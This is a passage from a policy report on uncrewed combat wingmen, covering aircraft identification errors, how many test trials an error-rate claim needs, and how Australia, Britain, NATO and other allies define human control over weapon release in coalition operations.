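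A surprising action can also be correct. In Search's example, one corner of a patrol area closes, and the software may cut across the area instead of following its edge, because it covers more ground that way. Pilots who override every surprise lose much of the software's benefit, but if they get used to surprises, they may let a real error pass. Search also describes a hypothetical fighter pilot who is racing toward an enemy and has time for only one command every five minutes. That pilot might not have noticed the turn across the patrol area.

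### How pilots and software identify distant aircraft

The strongest evidence that an aircraft is friendly is a valid reply to a coded radio challenge, because only a transponder with the right cryptographic key can send one. Friendly aircraft may also report their positions over a data link. Civilian transponders send anyone who queries them a four-digit code and usually an altitude, and many also broadcast their position.

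When an aircraft does not cooperate, the fighter has to rely on what its sensors can measure:

- The spinning blades at the front of a jet engine leave a pattern in the radar echo, which software can compare with a library of known engines. This works best when the radar is looking nearly straight into the intake.
- A high-resolution radar can measure roughly how long an aircraft is and which parts of it reflect most strongly.
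- A passive receiver can recognize the type of radar that the other aircraft is using.

Most of these measurements indicate an aircraft's type but not which side it is on. Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27, for instance. To judge which side an aircraft is on, a pilot or a program also needs other facts, such as where it took off or whether it is following an agreed route.

Each kind of evidence can fail. A friendly transponder may be silent or have the wrong code, and an enemy may jam its reply. Civilian codes are not secret, so a bomber can pretend to be an airliner by transmitting one. The software could avoid this mistake by ignoring civilian codes, but real airliners would then lose some protection. Radar can also be fooled. The American MALD, a small jet-powered decoy, can produce the radar echo of a much larger aircraft, and some jammers record a radar's pulses and send back altered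 copies that look like extra aircraft. Combining radar with infrared helps because a decoy that looks right on radar may give off too little heat.

Suppose 40 friendly and 4 hostile aircraft are in the area. One friendly aircraft in 50 fails to answer the challenge, and no hostile aircraft answers. On average, 0.8 friendly aircraft and 4 hostile ones will be silent, so one silent aircraft in six is friendly. Suppose the software also uses radar readings, which match a hostile aircraft for every hostile aircraft and for one friendly aircraft in 20. If the software labels an aircraft hostile only when it is silent and its radar reading matches, and the two kinds of error are independent, it will label only one friendly aircraft in 1,000 hostile (1/50 × 1/20).

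If the enemy jams half of the friendly replies, the figure rises to one in 40 (1/2 × 1/20), even though the software and the radar are no worse. The errors also may not be independent, because battle damage that disables a transponder could also change the engine's radar pattern.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

People make these mistakes too, even at close range. In April 1994, F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawks that they had first detected on radar. The Black Hawks were transmitting the wrong code for that area because nobody had told their crews to use a different one. The lead pilot also sent an encrypted challenge, which got a brief friendly response and then nothing. Controllers on an American radar plane knew about the helicopters but did not warn the pilots.

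Both pilots then flew past to look at the helicopters. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Iraq's Soviet-built Hind helicopters. The lead pilot identified them as Hinds. The wingman replied that he saw two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as confirmation that they were Hinds. The pilots fired about eight minutes after the first radar contact, so lack of time doesn't explain the error well.

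Software might have done better, because it could have kept the brief friendly response on record and given it proper weight, or received the radar plane's information about the helicopters directly. But the wrong identification code would have misled software too, and a recognition program whose library showed Black Hawks only without external tanks might have made the same visual mistake. As with the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, the error began with missing information, and neither a person nor a program would necessarily recover from that.

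The F-15 pilots' misunderstanding affected one flight on one day, while a fault in CCA software would be present in every aircraft running it. But engineers who find the fault can correct it across the fleet, and human expectations are harder to correct that widely.

Kendall wants the machine to outperform a person at their best, so testers would have to measure both on the same large set of encounters. If pilots wrongly label one harmless aircraft in 100 as hostile and the software one in 200, the pilots and the software would each have to classify about 4,700 harmless aircraft to give testers an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

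### How many trials a claimed error rate needs

Suppose the Air Force wants to claim that its software labels fewer than one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as hostile. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times:

chance of no errors = 0.999ⁿ

This falls below 5 percent when *n* reaches 2,995, so the Air Force could make its claim with 95 percent confidence after about 3,000 trials without an error. A single error would raise the number of trials needed.

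| Claimed error rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Even if HAVE HEAT's 27 intercepts had all been independent tests of identification, completed without error, they would support only a claim that the error rate is below about 11 percent. At the same pace of 27 encounters in eight flights, 3,000 encounters would take almost 900 flights.

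The trials also have to involve aircraft that the software should not shoot, because testers cannot tell from a thousand successful attacks on real enemies how often it would attack a friend. They also need a separate count of missed enemies, because software that classified every aircraft as friendly would pass a test that counted only attacks on friends. And 3,000 passes by the same T-38 in clear weather are closer to one trial repeated many times than to 3,000 independent trials.

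Even an error rate of one in 1,000 may be too high. At that rate, a force of CCAs that assesses 200 friendly and civilian aircraft a day would mislabel about six a month. A pilot might stop some of the resulting shots, but would have to rely mostly on the same sensor data the software used.

Simulation can supply millions of trials cheaply, but it only tests the software against sensors as engineers have modeled them. Data from crewed fighters might be a better source. The Air Force could run the software on this data during flights, without letting it control anything, and later compare its labels with what each aircraft really was. Fighters often encounter friendly jets and airliners, so 3,000 trials would not take long. Encounters with enemy aircraft would be much rarer, and enemies are unlikely to show their best deception in peacetime.

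### Why new software and new tactics weaken the result

A test result applies to the version of the software that was tested. Search notes that even software with ten thousand years of perfect training data would still make mistakes if its latest update contained a bug. The directive requires the Pentagon to retest software after changes to check that critical safety features have not degraded, and engineers could rerun all the recorded encounters on each new version overnight. Rerunning them is a good way to catch anything the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. It is weaker evidence of the new version's error rate, because engineers may have adjusted the software until it passed those recordings. To measure that rate, they would need some new encounters.

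Enemy tactics are a harder problem, because the 95 percent figure holds only if future encounters resemble the ones in the test. In the example with silent transponders, the Air Force could run many thousands of trials, correctly estimate the error rate at about one in 1,000, and then find that jamming had raised it to one in 40 on the first day of a war. More trials under the old conditions would not have helped. The tests would need people who try to fool the software and can change their methods after each attempt, and even they may not anticipate everything China's air force does.

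The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but gives no percentage, so the officials who approve a CCA would have to decide how rare mistakes should be and how sure they need to be that mistakes are that rare. They could reasonably set a stricter standard when software selects the targets than when a pilot reviews each one. Test evidence that mistakes are rare enough could also answer Anthropic's objection that today's general-purpose AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, if anyone wanted to use that kind of AI in such a weapon.

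A claim of sufficient confidence would be most useful if it included the conditions as well as the error rate. An example would be 95 percent confidence that a particular version labels fewer than one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as hostile, as long as replies from friendly transponders can get through. The Air Force could then program the CCA to detect when many friendly replies are missing and hold its fire until a person has checked the target against another source.

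## What allied countries require of their own uncrewed wingmen

Australia's MQ-28A Ghost Bat destroyed a target with a real missile seven months before an American CCA fired at a digital target. Britain, the Netherlands and other allies also plan to fly uncrewed wingmen. Each country states in its own terms what a person must do before such an aircraft fires. In a war, these aircraft would probably fight alongside American ones, perhaps under the direction of American pilots.

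### The Ghost Bat's missile test

The MQ-28 live-fire test took place over the Woomera range in South Australia on December 8, 2025 (Kadidal, *Australia announces new funding for MQ-28A after live-fire test*). Boeing, which makes the aircraft, described the sequence in a press release the next day. The MQ-28, an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar plane with a crew of controllers, took off from separate places. Once they were airborne, an operator on the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28, then identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorization from the E-7A and fired an AIM-120 missile. The target was a Phoenix Jet, an Australian-made target drone (Australian Department of Defence, 2025).

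Boeing called this an "autonomous weapon engagement", but under the American directive it would almost certainly be semi-autonomous, because people chose the target. It is also the clearest public example of a human in the loop for an armed wingman. The people who authorized the shot were in a different aircraft from the crew that identified the target, and they did not have to authorize it while flying a fighter. This is close to the arrangement that seems most likely to produce careful judgments, in which a controller in a radar plane checks the targets. However, the range presumably held only one intended target, so the test shows that people in one aircraft can authorize a shot by another, but it does not show that the E-7A's crew would have refused a bad target.

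The Australian department claimed only that the MQ-28 was "one of the first" CCAs to do this. Turkey's Kızılelma, a larger uncrewed fighter, had shot down a jet-powered target about a week earlier.

Australia added about A$1.4 billion to the program the day after the test. *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026) reports that the country is on track to have ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028. Its rules will therefore start to affect operational squadrons at about the same time as the American ones.

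### Australia's "system of control"

In a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Australia described human control as a "system of control" with many layers. The layers run from law and design, through testing, training and mission orders, to a review afterward. On this account, a pilot's approval is one possible layer, and a weapon could be under control even if nobody approved the individual shot. This closely resembles the American claim that judgment extends throughout a weapon's development and use.

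Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires Australia to review whether each new weapon would be lawful to use. Devitt and Copeland (2021) write in *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence* that these reviews are meant to ensure that forces operate weapons "within acceptable systems of control". The United States never joined the protocol and conducts its legal reviews under its own policy.

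In March 2026, Australia added a general policy on military AI, the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which makes human judgment and accountability "central to lawful, legitimate and responsible use of AI". An identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, must answer for each AI capability at each stage of its life. When a capability passes from one stage to the next, for example from purchase to service, the outgoing officer must first explain its risks and limits, and the department must document who takes over.

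The Accountable Officer must also choose a "control model" that suits the technology and make sure that users' training matches the risk. A control model is how people and the system interact. The policy's examples include a human in the loop, a human on the loop, teams of people and machines, and teams made up only of machines. The policy does not rank these models or reserve any for lethal weapons.

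The policy's examples of an Accountable Officer are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, rather than whoever approves the shot. These are senior people who run a program, and they would probably be at a desk when an MQ-28 fired. The policy also makes all personnel accountable for their own contributions, so the person who authorized the shot would still be responsible. But most of its detail concerns who is accountable for the machine, and very little concerns what anyone must know or do before a launch.

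The policy is binding on all personnel of the department and the armed forces, but it is not a statute and the department expects to update it. It would allow an order to attack, for 15 minutes, any fighter of a given type inside a defined area, if the Accountable Officer had chosen a control model that permits such orders and the legal review covered this use. The same order from an American pilot would need senior review or a waiver.

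Some Australian writers think this is too loose. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, argues that Australia has yet to choose a standard for human control, and describes its position at the UN talks as "permissive in form". In September 2025, 42 states at those talks issued a joint statement in favor of "meaningful human control", but Australia did not join them. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* recommends requiring decision-support AI to stop at certain points and wait for a person, and cites the American senior review as a precedent. American critics often call the American process weak, but on procedure it does seem stricter than Australia's.

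### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

On July 16, 2026, Luke Pollard, then a British defense minister, announced an uncrewed wingman for the Royal Air Force called Storm Fighter, describing it as a "guardian angel" and an "attack dog" for crewed jets. *The CCA Coronation Problem* (Cagliarini, 2026) reports a budget of £300 million, a demonstrator by 2030 and an ambition to fly one with a Typhoon fighter as early as 2027. Four days later, Britain had a new prime minister and a new defense secretary. The program appears to have survived, since the head of the Royal Air Force said in November that uncrewed fighters would start flying in British airspace in 2027.

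The British rule, which predates the aircraft, comes from a June 2022 policy paper that requires "context appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The paper is quoted in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), a parliamentary exchange in which the questioner asked how officers would learn which weapons and uses this allowed. It was a good question, because the phrase is as flexible as the US directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Article 36, a British group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, made a similar complaint in *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*. The group welcomed the admission that there is a line machines should not cross, but thought the policy lacked detail.

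The 2022 paper accepts that people could exercise control by supervising a system in real time or by setting its limits in advance. The second option amounts to exercising judgment before launch.

Ministers have since used the phrase in firmer statements. In February 2026, Pollard told Parliament that responsibility for decisions on the use of force "cannot be delegated to machines" (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026). In April he wrote that his department "explicitly rules out" developing or using autonomous capabilities that operate without such involvement (UK Ministry of Defence, *Armed Forces*, 2026). He had been asked whether the government could force AI companies to support fully autonomous lethal operations, the subject of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

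An earlier minister, James Cartlidge, had said that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them", Forces News reported. The United States has never made such a promise. It is unclear what the British promise excludes, because the government has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon, although a House of Lords committee urged it to in 2023. A wingman that chose its own targets within an area set by an officer, for example, might not count as "fully" autonomous.

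The policy may also loosen soon. Around the start of June 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining it and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop, but also that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". These statements are compatible only if the first describes the normal case. His government has since been replaced, and its successor does not appear to have published a new rule as of early December.

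Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, who leads the Royal Air Force, was more cautious in November, saying that technology "must enhance human judgement, not replace accountability", according to Forces News' *Airpower*. His statement is consistent with every version of the policy, including the one that Carns described, because an officer who sent a wingman into a defined area could still be accountable for what it shot.

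The rule binds the armed forces as policy. Since November 2024, JSP 936, an internal ministry directive on AI, has also required "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove. The government could change either without a vote in Parliament, though a minister who acted against their own statements to Parliament would face some political trouble. Under the 2022 paper's reading, the policy would probably allow the order to attack any fighter of a given type within a set area for 15 minutes, if the person who gave it understood how the uncrewed aircraft behaves. The order would not be allowed under Carns's description of the normal case, because nobody would approve the individual shots.

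### NATO, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan

NATO adopted principles for military AI in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. The most relevant one calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and adds that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Turkey all belong to NATO, so they share at least this principle. It is a political commitment rather than a legal one, and it would permit the 15-minute order if a commander took proper care. The Strategist's article credits NATO with oversight requirements similar to the American senior review. This seems to overstate the principle, which does not identify any official who must approve anything.

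The Netherlands has joined the American program. The two governments signed a letter of intent in October 2025, which a Dutch minister said would give his country "total access" (Breaking Defense, *Netherlands joins US for drone wingmen development*, 2025). The Dutch will contribute prototype aircraft and learn alongside Americans at the Experimental Operations Unit in Nevada (US Air Force, *USAF, Netherlands formalize partnership on Collaborative Combat Aircraft development*). Dutch pilots may therefore learn American practices for orders and approvals long before Dutch lawyers compare them with Dutch policy.

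In 2022 the Netherlands, Germany and five other European countries proposed at the UN talks that governments outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other lethal autonomous weapons. The proposal was a negotiating position and binds none of the seven. The ban would not cover a wingman with a commander's orders, a boundary and a time limit, because it is inside a chain of command and not completely outside human control. The 15-minute order would therefore fall in the regulated group.

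Japan has said at the UN talks that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. This states only an intention about development, and its scope depends heavily on what "fully" means, as in Britain. Japan is building the Tempest fighter with Britain and Italy, and Smyth expects Tempest to fly with uncrewed wingmen. If the three countries share the wingmen's software as well as the fighter, they will have to agree on which modes to install.

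### Whether the allied wording is really different

| Policy | Operative words | Whether they bind | Attack any fighter of a given type in a box for 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2026 | Outcomes "attributable to an identifiable Defence official" | Yes, as internal policy | Allowed if the control model and the legal review cover it |
| Britain, 2022 | "Context appropriate human involvement" | Yes, as internal policy | Probably allowed if a person set the limits with enough knowledge |
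| NATO, 2021 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Politically | Allowed if the commander took care |
| Netherlands, Germany and others, 2022 | A ban on weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | No | Allowed, though subject to regulation |
| Japan | No intention to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons | As a statement of intent | Unclear, because it depends on "fully" |

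Neither the allied policies nor the American one clearly forbids the order. On whether a person must approve each target, the allied policies therefore differ from the American standard mostly in wording. Each qualifies its key term, such as "judgment", "involvement", "oversight" or "care", with "appropriate" or a similar word, and officials decide what is appropriate.

The United States has fought to keep the word "control" out of UN texts, while Britain uses it. The Cove quotes the British framework as promising "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement". Because Britain defines control in terms the United States could accept, their disagreement is over wording. It would become substantive if a treaty specified what control requires, for instance that a supervisor must always be able to call off an attack.

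American and allied procedures differ. The United States defines a semi-autonomous weapon, excludes aircraft types from its definition of a target group and names the officials who must approve anything beyond that. No ally discussed here appears to have published an equivalent. An American program manager who wanted the 15-minute mode would know which approvals to seek, while an Australian one would mainly need to learn the Accountable Officer's view. Violations of the American rule would also be easier to identify, which is an advantage. Australia and Britain, however, have a treaty duty to review new weapons, which no deputy secretary can waive.

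### Whose rules decide a coalition shot

In September 2026, Lieutenant General Jason Hinds, who commands U.S. Air Forces in Europe and NATO's Allied Air Command, described two missions that his staff are working through with allies, according to Harper (2026), in *USAFE boss shares ‘vignettes’ for CCA drone employment in Europe*. In the first, CCAs shoot down attack drones and cruise missiles over NATO territory. In the second, they respond to an invasion by attacking air defenses and possibly troops. A NATO research center has written a paper on how members could train with, use and maintain the aircraft. Newdick (2026), in *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies*, says the United States aims to make a wide mix of allied CCAs work together.

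This work mostly concerns what the aircraft could do and whether they can exchange data. Neither Hinds nor any allied government appears to have said publicly who would have authority to approve a shot when the pilot and the aircraft come from different countries.

Technical cooperation is moving faster. The MQ-28 flew alongside aircraft from several services and countries in the American-led exercise Valiant Shield in the summer of 2026, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing Ghost Bat participates in US exercise* (2026). According to Aviation Week's *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S.*, a Boeing official said American and Australian fighter pilots will be technically able to take turns flying the same MQ-28.

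#### How coalitions handle national restrictions now

Countries that contribute aircraft to a coalition air campaign keep their own rules for using them. They tell the coalition commander beforehand about restrictions on their crews, called caveats, which might rule out certain targets, weapons or areas. The operations center that plans each day's missions tries to assign each country only missions it will accept. A national officer in the center, informally called the "red card holder", can refuse a mission on the country's behalf.

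The pilot is the last check on whether a strike follows national rules, and can apply a national caveat to a situation that nobody in the operations center foresaw. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Australian fighter pilots under American-led command reportedly broke off a number of attacks because they doubted that the targets met Australian rules.

This arrangement depends on the pilot and the aircraft having the same nationality, as they usually do. Exchange pilots are the closest to an exception, because they fly another country's aircraft but remain subject to their own country's law. Even so, the British government acknowledged in 2015 that British pilots serving with allied forces had taken part in strikes in Syria, although Parliament had voted against military action there in 2013.

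#### An American pilot and an Australian aircraft

If an American F-22 pilot takes over an Australian MQ-28 and wants to give it the 15-minute order, the pilot must still follow American rules of engagement. Directive 3000.09 probably applies too, since it covers American forces' use of these weapons and not just their purchase. If the MQ-28 has a mode that accepts the order, the Pentagon would need to have put that mode through senior review, or waived the review, before letting American squadrons use it in operations. The Australian policy also applies, because an Australian official is accountable for the aircraft.

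Both countries' rules therefore apply, and in practice the stricter rules prevail because either country can prevent the shot. The United States can order its pilots not to use the mode, and Australia can lock it before handing over the aircraft. Similarly, an Australian pilot directing an American CCA would follow Australian rules of engagement, within whatever limits the Americans had left in the software.

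The order to shoot one particular track raises fewer policy problems, since every country discussed here would accept it if a person had judged the target. Rules of engagement could still differ. If the American rules required less evidence that an aircraft is hostile than the Australian rules do, the American pilot could order an Australian missile fired at a target that an Australian pilot would have to refuse.

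#### Putting a caveat into the software

Australia could deal with this by keeping its own officer in the sequence, as the E-7A operator was in the Woomera test. A second check would shorten the time for each judgment only slightly if the officer checked one target while the pilot moved on to the next. At eight shots in 94 seconds, each person would have about 10 seconds per shot, compared with 12 for a pilot working alone. The bigger difficulty is getting the officer the same evidence as the pilot and a link to the aircraft, because the officer will often be farther away than the pilot, where jamming does more harm.

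An ally can instead load its caveats into the aircraft before takeoff. This works for a border, a list of forbidden targets or a rule to hold fire without a data link, but not for a restriction that depends on hostile intent. An ally that relies on preset limits is also exercising judgment before launch, even if its domestic policy requires a person to approve every shot.

Preset national limits could confuse a pilot whose wingmen come from different countries. If an American pilot lost contact with one American and one Dutch wingman, the American aircraft might finish an approved attack while the Dutch one turned for home. An order that only moves one aircraft into position might count as consent for the other to fire. In 2003, an officer accidentally launched a Patriot missile while keeping track of only one country's equipment. Allies could reduce this risk by agreeing on one meaning for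 each order and one default response to a lost link, and by using national caveats only to restrict where and what an aircraft may attack.

Hinds's first mission, against attack drones and cruise missiles, would be the easiest place to start because those targets have nobody on board. In September an Italian fighter shot down a suspected Russian drone over Lithuania. If a Dutch CCA under an American pilot had fired instead, the Dutch, American and Lithuanian governments would all have had a say in the shot. They would probably have agreed about a drone, but they would find it harder to agree about a crewed Russian fighter that had strayed across the border, so they would need to settle before takeoff whether the CCA may fire at crewed aircraft.

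They would also need to agree on who investigates a mistake. If the American pilot in an Australian MQ-28's chain of command approved an attack on an airliner, Australia's policy would require an Australian official to answer for the aircraft, even though an American had chosen the target. Australian investigators would want to see what the pilot's display showed, but that record might be stored in an American jet, in software the Pentagon classifies.
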